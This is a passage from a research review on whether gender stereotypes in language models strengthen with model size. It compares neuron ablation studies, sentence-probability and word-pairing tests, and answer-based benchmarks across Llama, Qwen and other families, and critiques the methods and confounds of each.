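The disagreement with the Gemma-2 study may be partly due to how much the researchers removed. Switching off only ten neurons in Llama lowered the expected gender's share by 4.1 percentage points on stereotypical prompts and by 1.4 on factual ones. This weakened the stereotypical association by 6% in relative terms and had little effect on factual gender, much like the Gemma-2 9B result. The larger loss of factual gender appeared with 50 neurons switched off. The two studies use different measures, but nobody has shown that an ablation strong enough to remove most of the stereotypes in Gemma-2 would leave name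 recognition intact.

Veloso and Schütze also found that in the middle layers, the connections in Llama's circuits mostly involve attention heads, while those in OLMo's mostly run between MLP layers. The two models have almost the same number of parameters, so a similar difference between an 8B model from one family and a 70B model from another would not be evidence of an effect of size.

### Location depends on the method

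Even within one model, two methods can place the association in different layers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) looked for important heads in Llama-7B, the only size whose mechanism they studied. One method measured how much each head directly raised the probability of the predicted word. The other switched off each head and measured how much the bias fell. Only four heads ranked in the top 20 by both methods. Two random lists of 20 from the model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the methods agree somewhat, but each misses most of the heads in the other's top 20.

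The first method counts only direct contributions to the output, so it favours late layers and misses heads that work through later components.

Other studies have used different methods on models of similar size. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for MLP neurons that respond differently to feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sentences. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) copied MLP activations between prompts in OLMo-7B-Instruct. *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) added noise to the input of GPT-2 XL (1.5B) and of GPT-J, a 6B model from another developer, then restored parts of the original activations to see which parts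 brought the bias back.

| Model | Method | Where the largest effects were |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Direct contribution of heads to the output | Layers 15–31 |
| Llama-7B | Switching off heads | Spread over all layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B | MLP neurons that differ by gender of the text | Layers 1–3 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | Copying MLP activations from another prompt | Layer 18 |
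| GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Restoring activations after adding noise | Early MLP layers at the occupation, late attention layers at the last word |
| GPT-2 XL | Changing attention weights from the pronoun | Layers 16–17 of 48 |

GPT-2 XL appears twice in the table, with attention effects in different places. Vig and colleagues examined attention from a pronoun to the two people in a WinoBias sentence. Cai and colleagues examined attention at the end of prompts like "The nurse is crying because", before the model has produced a pronoun. The heads that interpret "she" may differ from those that help predict it.

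The neurons that You and colleagues found in early layers probably reflect the sentences in their datasets. In the larger of the two datasets, every sentence contains a gendered or gender-neutral term and a matching pronoun, so the first layers can detect gender from the words themselves. This is factual gender, and a neuron that responds to "she" may play no part in linking "nurse" to "she". With the smaller dataset, the same method found very few neurons in Llama, most of them in the first layer and the last few layers. Two older methods they tested for comparison found more neurons in later layers.

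You and colleagues argue that the neurons they identified are the more accurate set. They asked the models to rewrite sentences in a given gender and switched off the neurons for the other two categories. The share of gendered words changed by less than one percentage point in every setting, with fewer unwanted changes than under the older methods. Two raters judged that 99.0% and 94.4% of the rewrites had the requested gender, compared with 85.4% and 86.9% without the intervention. This is good evidence that the neurons affect how a model carries out an explicit request about gender. You and colleagues didn't test whether the neurons matter for stereotypes or in models above 8B parameters.

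Ahsan and colleagues show where gender can be inserted, which may not be where the model stores it. In 94% of OLMo's descriptions of patients with multiple sclerosis, the patient was a woman. The researchers took the MLP activation for "Male" in "The patient is Male" and copied it to the end of the disease's name at layer 18. At normal strength, this didn't change the patient's gender, but at double strength it made every patient a man. A similar intervention with the activation for "prostate", at five times its normal strength, changed "she" in 25 of 26 sentences about stereotypically female occupations. The model evidently uses gender information from this position, but an activation amplified several times can have effects it never has in ordinary use. Race was harder to change. It involved layer 4 as well as layers 18–20, and the intervention worked better on several neighbouring layers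 at once.

Cai and colleagues compared models of two sizes, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the models come from different developers and families. The early MLP layers and late attention layers stood out more in GPT-J, while some later MLP layers also contributed in GPT-2 XL. Cai and colleagues relate this to the models' different parameters. However, they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time in both models, which is about 21% of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and 36% of GPT-J's 28. Restoring a larger share of a model should bring back more of its bias, so the stronger effects in GPT-J may come from the method. A comparison between Llama 3 8B and 70B would have the same problem unless researchers restored the same share of layers in both.

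The most detailed account of retrieval is still the one for Llama-7B. Yu and Ananiadou traced the computation for "The nurse is a", after which the model gives "woman" a higher probability than "man", and "The guard is a", after which it does the reverse. At the occupation word, an MLP neuron in layer 11 that promotes female words has an activation of 0.15 for the nurse and −0.04 for the guard. A head in layer 18 carries the gender information to the last position, where its most relevant unit has opposite signs for the two occupations. A neuron in layer 20 then further promotes female words, with an activation of 1.09 for the nurse and −0.03 for the guard. In these two sentences, the model computes gender at the occupation word and moves the result to the last position, rather than moving the occupation and computing gender there. Repeating the analysis on a larger Llama would directly test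 whether size changes the computation.

Any such account must be checked by switching components off, because neurons that look important may not be. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) used probes to find attention units that distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences in GPT-2 Small (117M) and Llama 3.2 1B, one size from each family. The sentences covered race, religion and profession as well as gender. Switching off the units that contributed most to the probes had little effect on how likely the models were to produce stereotypes.

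The opposite error is also possible, since an ablation may reduce bias by damaging the whole model. Two MLP neurons in layer 2 of Llama-7B ranked among the most important for gender, but Yu and Ananiadou found that they respond to the marker at the start of the text, before the model has processed any occupation. Switching off just these two reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic. If one model in a family depends more on such neurons than a model of another size does, the same ablation could appear to remove gender bias in only one of them. Researchers who compare sizes therefore need to test each model on unrelated tasks after every ablation.

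## Tests of association strength in released models

Interventions need access to a model's internals and have rarely covered more than one size per family. Tests of a model's output are much easier to run, and researchers have run them on whole families, including models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. The tests described here compare the probabilities a model assigns to words and sentences or have it pair words, mostly without asking directly for views on women and men. Most find stronger associations in larger models, but larger models are also better at taking tests, which makes this result harder to interpret.

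### Fewer errors, but more stereotyped ones

Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, found that two tests of the same model families can give opposite answers. Their models, from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5 families, are older designs that fill in missing words, and the largest has 3B parameters. In one test, the models filled the gap in sentences such as "[blank] worked as a nurse". The score compares "she" with "he" after removing any general preference for one pronoun, much as Ali and colleagues did in their BERT experiment. It is positive when the model favours the pronoun that matches most US workers in the occupation. The average score rose with size in RoBERTa and T5. (A software problem ruled out DeBERTa.)

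The other test used Winogender sentences such as "The engineer informed the client that she would need more time". Tal and colleagues fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then used that task to check which person a model took the pronoun to mean. Larger models made fewer errors overall and fewer gender errors, in which replacing "he" with "she" changed the model's answer.

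To reconcile the two results, the researchers examined the remaining errors. They called an error stereotypical if the model made it only when the pronoun contradicted the occupation's stereotype.

| Model | Gender errors as a share of all errors | Stereotypical errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| DeBERTa large | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 0.41 | 0.41 |
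| RoBERTa base | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| T5 base | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| T5 large | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| T5 3B | 0.17 | 0.16 |

In all three families, the stereotypical share grows with size, but larger models don't necessarily make more stereotypical errors. DeBERTa's gender errors fell in number while their share of all errors doubled, so its total errors must have more than halved. The number of stereotypical errors therefore rose by at most about a fifth, and may have fallen. Larger models probably stopped making errors caused by misreading a sentence, which left those caused by the stereotype.

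### Sentence probabilities in 30 languages

*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on decoder-only families. It covers 24 models from six families, tested in English and 29 other European languages.

Rowe and colleagues started from GEST, a set of 3,565 English sentences created in consultation with gender experts. Each sentence belongs to one of 16 stereotypes, seven about women (such as "women are beautiful") and nine about men (such as "men are leaders"). In English, a sentence like "I am emotional" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, so the researchers add "he said" or "she said". In Slovak, the adjective changes with the speaker's gender, from "Som emotívny" for a man to "Som emotívna" for a woman. They machine-translated the sentences and discarded translations with low estimated quality, which left about 71,000. Professional translators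 agreed with the gender labels for 95.9% of a sample.

For each version of a sentence, the researchers calculate the average log-probability per token, $\bar\ell$. The relative likelihood of the masculine version is

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar\ell_{\text{masc}} - \bar\ell_{\text{fem}})}}$$

and is 0.5 if the model finds both versions equally likely. The published formula has the two terms the other way round, which would make $r$ the relative likelihood of the feminine version. Stereotyped models would then have stereotype rates below 1, whereas the reported rates are above 1. The mistake is therefore almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the results.

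The average of $r$ over all sentences for a stereotype is its masculine rate. Dividing the mean masculine rate for stereotypes about men, $q_m$, by the mean for stereotypes about women, $q_f$, gives the stereotype rate:

$$g = \frac{q_m}{q_f}$$

A rate of 1 means no stereotyping. Small departures from 1 can reflect strong associations, because $\bar\ell$ is an average over the whole sentence and usually only one or two words differ. For example, if a model finds "he" seven times as likely as "she" after a sentence of 12 tokens, the difference in $\bar\ell$ is log 7 divided by 12, or about 0.16, so $r$ is only 0.54. If the model prefers "she" equally strongly after sentences about women, $q_f$ is 0.46 and the stereotype rate is just 1.18.

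Even the smallest models had rates above 1, and the rate rose with size in all four families that Rowe and colleagues tested at more than one size: Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 14B), Llama (1B to 8B), and two families built for European languages, EuroLLM (1.7B and 9B) and Salamandra (2B and 7B). They tested the other two families, Teuken and Aya Expanse, at one size each. The paper plots the rates without listing them, so the exact steepness of the trend is unclear. Instruction tuning did not consistently lower the rate, and some instruction-tuned models had higher rates than their base models.

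Models often prefer masculine forms in general, and this preference may change as models grow. Such a change could distort comparisons of size because the stereotype rate is a ratio. If the two masculine rates are 0.55 and 0.45, the stereotype rate is 1.22; if both rise by 0.10, it drops to 1.18, although the gap between them is the same. For Qwen2.5, however, Rowe and colleagues also measured how far each stereotype departs from the model's average masculine rate. Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes became stronger with size on this measure too. The exceptions were "women are weak", "men are providers" and "men are sexual", which were weak or reversed in most models.

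The Qwen2.5 trend covers five sizes in both base and instruction-tuned versions, so it is unlikely to be noise from a single run. It could still come from differences in training text, which Alibaba hasn't described for each size. The Llama trend is harder to interpret. Rowe and colleagues list the two smaller models as Llama 3.1, but Meta released its 1B and 3B models as Llama 3.2, after pruning and distillation. The study doesn't include Qwen2.5-72B or the 70B and 405B Llama models.

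### Sex characteristics and urban spaces

Two other studies include the larger Llama models. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) measured how strongly 16 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families associate gender with biological sex. They used prompts about ten sex characteristics, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and compared the probabilities of the endings "a man", "a woman" and five others, including "transgender" and "nonbinary". The score is higher when the model favours the conventional ending over the other six.

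Scores ranged from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model (60.5M parameters) to 3.22 for Mixtral (46.7B). Across all 16 models, the rank correlation between size and score was 0.89.

This correlation overstates the evidence for an effect of size, because the largest models are also the most recent and come from different developers. Comparisons within families are less confounded, and in all five families the largest model scored higher than the smallest. This would happen by chance about one time in 32 if size had no effect.

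Part of the rise may have little to do with women and men, because five of the seven endings are rare terms. A model that learns how rare they are will give them lower probabilities, which raises the score. Hafner and colleagues found that T5-3B gave these terms lower probabilities than unrelated nouns such as "windscreen". The test also includes prompts close to factual gender, such as linking "male" with "a man". The researchers point out, though, that a strong link between gender and sex can still harm transgender people, for example if a medical system assumes the wrong anatomy.

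Su, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SPAGBias*, tested associations between gender and 62 urban spaces, such as kitchens, garages and beauty salons. They asked instruction-tuned models "Who is more likely to be found in the kitchen? Men or women?" and sampled several answers for each space. If $p$ is the share of answers that are "men", the strength of the association is

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

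Association strength is 0 for an even split, 0.53 for a nine-to-one split, and 1 if the model always gives the same answer. The average strength was 0.77 for Llama 3 8B and 0.96 for Llama 3 70B, but 0.91 for both Qwen2 7B and Qwen2 72B. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are consistently more biased, but this is true only of the Llama pair. They also compare a 7B DeepSeek chat model with DeepSeek-R1, but those two differ in far more than size.

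The Qwen2 pair is better controlled, since both models drew on the same dataset, while the two Llama 3 models have different training cutoffs. But a model that already scores 0.91 has little room to score higher.

The rise in Llama's association strength may largely reflect more confident answers. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable words. When Su and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.5, Llama 3 8B's strength rose from 0.77 to 0.93, almost the 70B model's level, although its weights had not changed. Reversing the order of "men" and "women" in the question had a similar effect on strength and also changed many of the answers.

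The two Qwen2 models also disagreed about particular spaces, which the averages don't show. Their shares of "men" answers for a given space differed by 0.32 on average. If each model always gave one answer per space, that difference would mean they disagreed on about 20 of the 62. Equal average strength at two sizes therefore doesn't mean that the models hold the same associations.

### Word-pairing tests

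The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair words such as "woman" and "family". *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to language models, which have no comparable reaction times. The model gets a shuffled list of words and must write one of two names or group words after each.

In one example, GPT-4 labelled 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy". It wrote "girl" after seven subjects, of which five were arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven, of which five were sciences. The score is

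$$\frac{\text{arts among "girl" subjects}}{\text{all "girl" subjects}} + \frac{\text{sciences among "boy" subjects}}{\text{all "boy" subjects}} - 1 = \frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 \approx 0.43$$

A fully stereotyped answer scores 1, a balanced one 0 and a fully reversed one −1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes and found that larger models tended to score higher. OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't disclosed the sizes of four of these models, so the ordering by size is approximate. The best comparison is within Meta's Llama 2 chat models, where the 13B and 70B tended to show stronger associations than the 7B. In a companion test, models made decisions such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. Bias in these decisions showed no relation to size.

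Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, applied a similar test to base models from 1B to 405B parameters. Each model filled two gaps, as in "[blank] relates to career as [blank] relates to family", from a list of names that included both groups. A run counted as stereotyped if both choices matched the stereotype. To measure explicit bias, they completed the sentence with the stereotyped groups and had the model rate its agreement on a five-point scale. Only "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as stereotyped.

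Averaged over six topics, three of them about gender, implicit bias rose with model size and explicit bias fell. About 72% of the 405B model's word pairings were stereotyped, but it agreed with only 3% of the stereotyped statements.

The amount of training text explains little of the trend among the larger models. According to Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B were trained on 9 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 8B and 70B and Llama 3.1 405B were trained on 15 trillion. Training data therefore increases with size only between 3B and 8B, where Meta's training method also changes. The three Llama 2 sizes in the study, from 7B to 70B, were all trained on 2 trillion tokens.

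The baseline for the implicit score is a bigger problem because it depends on how the model picks names. If the list has five names from each group and a model picks two different names at random, it makes the stereotyped pairing with probability 5/10 × 5/9, or about 0.28. A model that always picks one name from each group but has no association scores 0.5. The score can therefore rise from 0.28 to 0.5 just because larger models pick one name from each group more often. Only a score above 0.5 requires an association, so the 0.72 at 405B is good evidence of one, but a low score in a small model isn't good evidence that the association is weak.

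The explicit scores may also be lower because base models misunderstand the questions. They aren't trained to answer questionnaires, and the score divides by all runs, so an unusable answer counts as unbiased. The instruction-tuned 405B model agreed with stereotypes in about 21% of runs on average, much more often than the base model. Its results on the three gender topics follow.

| Topic | Stereotyped word pairings | Agreement with the stereotype |
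|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Male- and female-dominated occupations | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Science and arts | 0.59 | 0.10 |

Explicit gender bias persists in the 405B model. Zhao and colleagues found that training the 1B and 3B models on human preferences for harmless answers nearly eliminated explicit bias and left implicit bias about the same, but Meta's tuning of the 405B model evidently had a different effect.

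### Associations with dialect

A word-pairing test names the groups, so a capable model may recognise it as a test of stereotypes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues avoided this in a study of race, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave models texts in African American English and in Standardized American English, without mentioning race, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives describing the speaker. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

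When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its strongest associations were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". When the prompts used African American dialect without mentioning race, the strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". A single feature of the dialect, such as "ain't" or a missing "is", was enough to evoke negative stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked stronger ones. The researchers tested whether a general bias against dialects or nonstandard spelling could explain the results, and found that it couldn't.

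"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" reports that, across 12 models from five families, including GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, larger size does not reduce hidden prejudice against speakers of African American English. Training on human feedback widened the gap between this prejudice and what the models say about Black people when asked directly. A similar test for gender could use texts in which only the topic or style suggests the writer's gender.

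### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word-pairing test with and without this reasoning, using 15 of the original stereotypes and 50 runs for each.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
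|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Apsel and Jones found that reasoning reduced the average score by about 69% in both GPT and Claude, but the changes in Gemini and Llama were not significant. The link between gender and career had the second-largest reduction among the stereotypes. The Claude result is the most informative because they switched reasoning on and off in a single model. The GPT result compares two different models, and for Llama they could only add an instruction to reason step by step.

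They then ran the same test with words that have no social content. "Cause" and "restore" are both neutral, but "cause" tends to appear near bad things and "restore" near good ones. The models' pairings followed this pattern, and reasoning made no significant difference in any model, so it doesn't weaken learned word associations in general. GPT and Claude may have detected the stereotypes and corrected for them, as their safety training would encourage, but Apsel and Jones didn't analyse the written reasoning to check.

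These tests covered only one model size per family. A large model that reasons by default could score lower than a small one that answers immediately, even if the large model's underlying associations are stronger.

### Closer fit or better comprehension

Rowe and colleagues argue that gender associations strengthen with model size because stereotypes are complex patterns in text, which more powerful models capture better. Pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, and larger models generally match them more closely. On this view, a small model really has a weaker or cruder association between "nurse" and "she".

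The rival explanation is that the small model has the association but the test fails to reveal it. To show a stereotype in a word-pairing test, a model must follow the instructions, keep track of a long list and use both names. Bai and colleagues warn that a model with no implicit bias may be unable to detect stereotypes.

Better comprehension is a less convincing explanation for why scores rise with size on the simplest tests. Filling the gap in "[blank] worked as a nurse" involves no instructions, yet the score still rose with size in RoBERTa and T5. EuroGEST has no instructions either, although the model has to connect a quoted sentence with its speaker. The BERT experiment by Ali and colleagues also suggests that the training text matters, since the corpus determined whether the gender gap rose or fell with size. If larger models scored higher only because they understood the test better,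 the gap should have risen with either corpus.

However, GPT-2 models showed no rise on a simple test that used plain occupation prompts. Better comprehension could explain much of the difference between the smallest models and the rest on word-pairing tests.

EuroGEST includes a comparison that doesn't depend on size, in which models generally had higher stereotype rates in the languages their developers officially support. This fits both explanations, because more text in a language teaches a model both the stereotypes in that text and the grammar it needs to show them.

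A direct way to separate the explanations is to compare each model with its training text. For an occupation $y$, let

$$m_y = \log\frac{p(\text{she} \mid y)}{p(\text{he} \mid y)}, \qquad c_y = \log\frac{n(\text{she}, y)}{n(\text{he}, y)}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and $n$ counts how often each pronoun follows the same kind of sentence in the training text. If larger models fit the text more closely, the distance between $m_y$ and $c_y$ should shrink with size, even where this makes the association weaker. Suppose "she" is twice as common as "he" after "The librarian said that", but a small model favours "she" by four to one. A larger model should then come closer to two to one. If the difference is only in comprehension, scores should move away from zero as models grow, with no particular tendency to stop at the level in the text. Pythia is suited to this test because its training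 text is public.

Word-pairing tests need a control with no social content, such as the lists that Apsel and Jones used, at every size in a family. If scores for "cause" and "restore" rise with size as steeply as those for "girl" and "boy", the rise is little evidence of a change in gender associations. If the control score levels off at 7B while the gender score keeps rising, better comprehension is an unlikely cause of the later increase. For EuroGEST, sentences with factual gender, such as "I am his sister", could serve as the control.

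Activations can also help explain why models differ on a word-pairing test. Suppose an 8B model shows an association between gender and occupations in the test, but a 1B model doesn't. If both models encode the gender of occupations equally clearly, relative to random directions in each, the difference probably lies in retrieval or in understanding the task. If the encoding is also weaker in the 1B, that model has probably learned less about gender.

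## Tests of answers and judgements in released models

Many researchers test models' answers to questions, because that is how most people use models. They ask which of two people a statement fits, whether an action was moral, or what gender a patient probably is. An association between "nurse" and "she" can influence the answer, but so can the model's ability to interpret the question and its tuning to decline some requests. Almost every model in these tests is instruction-tuned, and all of these influences may change with parameter count, so it isn't surprising that the results disagree about the effect of size, even within one family.

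### Two benchmarks for Qwen2.5

*McBE* (Lan, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 in Chinese at 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B. The average score across 12 kinds of bias improved with size, but by less at each step. *CoBia* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner, 2025) tested the 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 models in English and found no clear relation between size and bias.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only the 7B and the 32B appear in both studies, and the 32B does better than the 7B in both. In CoBia, the 32B did best of all five sizes, ahead of even the 72B. McBE includes nothing above 32B, so it couldn't have shown a larger model doing worse than the 32B.

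The benchmarks also measure different things. McBE has five tasks, each scored from 0 to 100, where a higher score is supposed to mean less bias. Two of them concern the model's own preferences. In preference computation, Lan and colleagues fill a gap in a sentence with several alternative words and compare how probable the model finds each version:

$$\text{score} = 100\,e^{-rV}, \qquad r = \frac{2e}{3} \approx 1.81$$

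Here $V$ is the variance of the sentences' negative log-probabilities, so a model that assigns every version the same probability scores 100. In scenario selection, the model reads two versions and chooses the one that describes the more likely event. A similar formula turns the variance in how often it chose each version into a score.

The other three tasks test whether the model recognises bias. The model names the type of bias in a sentence, explains what is biased about it, and rates how severe the bias is. Answers closer to those of human annotators score higher. The table gives the scores for gender, with their average.

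| Task, gender sentences only | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference computation | 88.0 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| Scenario selection | 93.1 | 91.1 | 88.3 | 87.9 |
| Naming the type of bias | 23.3 | 34.4 | 30.3 | 50.8 |
| Explaining the bias | 69.3 | 75.1 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Rating its severity | 60.0 | 53.1 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Average | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.1 | 78.1 |

For gender, the average rose by 1.9, 3.5 and 6.0 points, so the gains grew with model size. About 90% of the total rise came from naming the type of bias and rating its severity. A model can become much better at recognising a stereotype in someone else's sentence and still rely on that stereotype itself. On the two tasks that concern the model's own preferences, one gender score rose by less than 2 points and the other fell by about 5.

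The drop in scenario selection scores is weak evidence that stereotypes get stronger, though. Each pair of sentences appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first sentence would choose every sentence equally often and score 100. Lan and colleagues similarly argue that small models do well on this task because they choose inconsistently, and that this is why earlier benchmarks found more bias in larger models. One of their examples is a Chinese question-answering benchmark on which the GLM family's bias score rose from 0.436 at 350M parameters to 0.504 at 130B.

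CoBia tests whether a model will reject a biased claim that it appears to have made. Nikeghbal and colleagues constructed conversations in which the model seems to have said something negative about a social group, then asked a follow-up question that assumes the claim is true. A second model judged whether the answer accepted the claim. Averaged over six social categories, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the claim in at least one of two conversation formats about 84% of the time, compared with 36% when the researchers asked the question without the conversation.

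To do well on CoBia, a model has to reject something already in the conversation. Whether it does so probably depends more on its tuning than on how strongly it associates particular traits with women or men. Gender is also only one of the six categories in the score. Nikeghbal and colleagues found no obvious explanation for the 32B model's good result. With only one model per size, a small difference in how Alibaba tuned the 32B model would be enough to produce this result. The 3B model reacted differently from the rest to the two conversation formats, which the researchers attributed to its weaker ability to follow instructions.

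So neither benchmark is good evidence about whether the link between "nurse" and "she" changes between the small and large Qwen2.5 models. McBE's preference computation comes closest because it needs no instructions, and its gender score hardly changes between 1.5B and 32B.

### Predicting a patient's gender

Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, make a claim that comes very close to the question of how size affects the storage of gender associations. They took 958 patient records from a French hospital and reduced each one to a list of social circumstances, such as occupation, marital status, and tobacco and alcohol use. French marks gender on most occupations, so they replaced words like "infirmière" (a female nurse) with "infirmier/infirmière". The models then predicted each patient's gender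 on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for uncertain. For predictions $x_i$ on $n$ patients, the bias score is

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - 4)^2}$$

with a plus sign if the predictions lean male overall. It can reach 3 in either direction. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65.

The score depends heavily on how confident a model is. A model that answered 6 for every patient would score 2 without linking gender to any occupation. Ngo and colleagues also gave the models the same lists with the gendered word forms left in, and this comparison, on 100 records, helps to interpret the score.

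| Model | With gendered word forms | Without them | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.35 | 1.56 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.35 | 0.97 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.85 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

With the gendered forms left in, a high score is not a fault, since a model that identified every patient correctly with full confidence would score 3. Without them, a careful model should move toward 4. Llama 3.1 8B barely moves. It seems to answer confidently with or without evidence, while Llama 3.3 70B becomes more cautious when the evidence is removed. The models differ in how readily they commit to an answer, but the 70B's associations could be just as strong. Llama 3.3 is also a later release than Llama 3.1, so the comparison reflects any other changes Meta made as well as size.

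The two Qwen2.5 models score almost the same, but Ngo and colleagues found that the models base their predictions on different circumstances. Being married or in a relationship was highly influential for the 7B model but for none of the other eight models in the study. The researchers suggest from this that parameter count affects how models encode and retrieve demographic patterns.

That goes well beyond the evidence. The study measures only what the models express, and two models with identical encodings could use different parts of them when they answer. Ngo and colleagues also assume that both sizes had the same training data, but Alibaba has not published enough to establish this. Both Qwen models mostly avoid gendered predictions, so the tests for individual circumstances use only a minority of the answers. An association may be statistically significant in one model and not in the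 other even if the two hardly differ, and the study doesn't test the difference itself. The difference could also be due to the random seed.

The pattern is reversed in Llama. The 8B and 70B models score quite differently, but male and female predictions go with much the same circumstances in both. If size changed how models of this scale represent demographic patterns, one would expect some sign of it here too, especially because the two models come from different releases.

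### Judging the same act by a man and a woman

Llama models seem to show the opposite result on moral judgements, with more bias in the larger model. Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, wrote 908 pairs of short stories, with the main character's gender differing within each pair. In one pair, Bill or Sarah drinks wine while talking to people at a party. The model labels the character's behaviour "moral", "immoral", "both" or "can't say". A pair counts as a mismatch if one character gets a clear verdict and the other gets the opposite verdict or an ambiguous one.

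The researchers tested each model with two prompts, one that asked only for the label and one that also asked for reasoning. Their main results come from the prompt that asked for reasoning, and they break these down by which character the model judged more leniently. The last two columns are calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Mismatches, label only | Mismatches, with reasoning | More lenient to the woman | More lenient to the man |
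|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 265 | 94 | 77 | 17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 109 | 91 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 119 | 52 | 44 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 113 | 97 | 16 |

When the prompt asks for reasoning, the 70B model has more mismatches than the 8B in both releases, and Bajaj and colleagues conclude that bias increases with parameter count. But when the prompt asks only for a label, the 8B has more. They attribute this to small models being bad at judging accurately without reasoning. That is plausible, but it means that erratic answers can also cause mismatches, so the number of mismatches isn't a clean measure of gender bias under either prompt.

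As a check, Bajaj and colleagues replaced the main character's name with another name of the same gender in 100 stories about men and 100 about women. GPT-3.5 changed its verdict in 14% of the stories about men and 12% of those about women, compared with mismatches in 24% of pairs when the gender changed. So roughly half of its mismatches might have nothing to do with gender. They didn't repeat the check with Llama, whose mismatch rates with reasoning run from 6% to 12%.

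The direction of the mismatches is more informative, because erratic answers should favour men and women about equally often. Subtracting the last column from the one before it leaves 60 and 73 pairs for Llama 3 8B and 70B, and 36 and 81 for Llama 3.1. The difference between sizes is small enough to be chance for Llama 3 but not for Llama 3.1, at least when the only chance considered is in which stories were chosen. Llama 3.1 is also the release in which both sizes have the same training cutoff. However, Bajaj and colleagues selected stories for which a version of GPT-3.5 gave different verdicts for men and women or an uncertain verdict, and these stories may not suit models of other sizes equally well.

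In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in long, open-ended answers. They built GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to behaving badly and asks for an opinion. In one, the user has spent money meant for a shared beekeeping project on something else. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, rates each reply on six measures, including the number of punitive words, the share of the reply that lectures or accuses, and whether the user gets all the blame.

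All ten large models were harsher on men. In relationship conflicts, replies to men had on average 3.3 more punitive words, and the rate of full blame was 23 percentage points higher. In public conflicts, the blame gap was about 6 points. Part of the difference between these gaps may come from the design. The relationship scenarios compare, for example, a man who mistreats his girlfriend with a woman who mistreats her boyfriend, which changes the victim's gender as well as the narrator's. The public scenarios change only the narrator's gender.

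Si and colleagues ran Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B. The gap existed at every size, and larger models were more punitive and more inclined to lecture men than women. Larger models may write longer replies, which could widen the gap in the number of punitive words. If a reply to a man has twice as many punitive words as a reply to a woman, doubling the length of both also doubles the gap. The lecturing measure avoids this problem because it is a percentage, and it showed the same trend.

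The ratings seem sound. With GPT-5.4 as the rater instead, the gap had the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three human annotators, who didn't know the narrator's gender, agreed with the automatic ratings on 76% to 83% of the sampled pairs, depending on the measure.

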